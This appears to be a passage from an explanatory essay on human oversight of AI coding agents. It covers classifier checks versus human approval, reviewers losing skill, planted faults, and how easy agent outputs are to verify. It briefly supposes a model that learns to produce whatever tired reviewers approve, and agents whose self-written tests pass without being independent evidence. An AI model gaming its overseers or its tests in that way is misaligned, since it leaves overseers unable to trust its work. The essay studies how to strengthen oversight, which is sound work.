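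Users' reactions can help reviewers choose what to inspect. OpenAI used AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its published rules for how models should behave. Reviewers who start with such conversations could find roughly twice as many violations per hour. The judges also found some problems that the users apparently hadn't noticed. But a sample of unhappy users will include few people who were pleased with a wrong answer, so it cannot replace reading conversations chosen at random.

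### Should automated checks replace routine approval?

The best evidence for replacing routine human approval is that people are bad at it. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked most of the planted dangerous commands, while paid testers approved most of them. Trębacz and colleagues add that constant approval requests can make people less safe, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions. An automatic check may therefore be an improvement even if it is worse than a careful person, since few users stay careful for hundreds of requests.

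It also lets agents work for much longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning.

There is less published evidence on what the automatic checks miss. Trębacz and colleagues' example does not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. At Gusto, about 10% of one team's session transcripts contained a denial, and Vorwerck cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But some of the denials may be false alarms, and the figure does not count any dangerous actions that the classifier allowed. As in the scanning loop, someone needs to read a random sample of the approved actions.

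Both companies are also describing their own products, and Vorwerck interviewed satisfied customers. Even these customers check some work themselves. The Nuro engineer reads every code review that Claude writes for him before it goes out, and an engineer at Gusto verifies each action that affects the company's live infrastructure. The evidence against routine approval is much stronger than the evidence against human review of high-stakes decisions.

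### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues agree that human approval works badly now, but they want developers and employers to redesign it. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who let agents do the work gradually lose the skills they need to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice but is left with the rare and difficult problems.

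This would also undermine the scanning loop, because someone has to recognise a new fault before anyone can write a scanner for it, and someone has to label the outputs used to measure the scanner's errors.

There is still little evidence that people who review agents lose skill over the long term. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation, studies of general AI use and developers' accounts of their own experience. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not measure the ability to find faults. More relevant research on developers who use agents found that even experienced ones assume an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These habits could come from time pressure as much as from lost skill.

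One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than following an agent through many steps, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better-behaved models will need less oversight. They answer that a model trained on approval from tired reviewers may learn to produce whatever those reviewers let through.

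Their proposed remedies include letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together, which is close to brief inspection of a complete output. They also propose that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that no one who benefits from an approval be allowed to give it. To maintain their skills, people would regularly do the underlying task without AI.

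They also suggest planting known faults and giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss one. A single miss means little if the reviewer normally misses 60% of faults. A team would need about 80 planted faults before a change and another 80 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share caught had fallen from 40% to 20%. Tracking how long people spend on reviews takes less work, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers could also simply leave the page open for longer.

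Replacing routine approval does not necessarily make the loss of skill worse, because clicking through requests is poor practice for finding faults. It could help if people used the time saved to read whole outputs or do some tasks themselves, but they will get less practice if they only start more agents. A company could test whether unaided work helps by randomly assigning some reviewers a day of it each fortnight and later comparing how many faults each group finds in the same outputs without AI help.

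### Fitting the check to the task and the user

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that the right check depends on who is doing it and what the agent has made. Experienced programmers tend to inspect the code, while beginners rely more on explanations and visible results. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing agents' code.

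They are sceptical of using tests as the standard check for everything. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they reflect what the user wanted. It may also be hard to define a pass for a chart or a web page. They recommend visual previews and interactive summaries in such cases.

A check may suit users without making their verdicts more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as signs that an answer was right. Explanations written for beginners could encourage this mistake.

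Wang and colleagues propose measuring how easy an output is to verify by how often users judge it correctly. This is better than asking whether users feel confident, but it can be misleading when faults are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, someone who approves everything will be right 98% of the time. Measuring hit and false alarm rates separately for each kind of user and task would avoid this problem and show which approvals a team can rely on. For example, someone who can't read code may see from a preview that a web page looks wrong, but not that the program behind it writes passwords to a log file.
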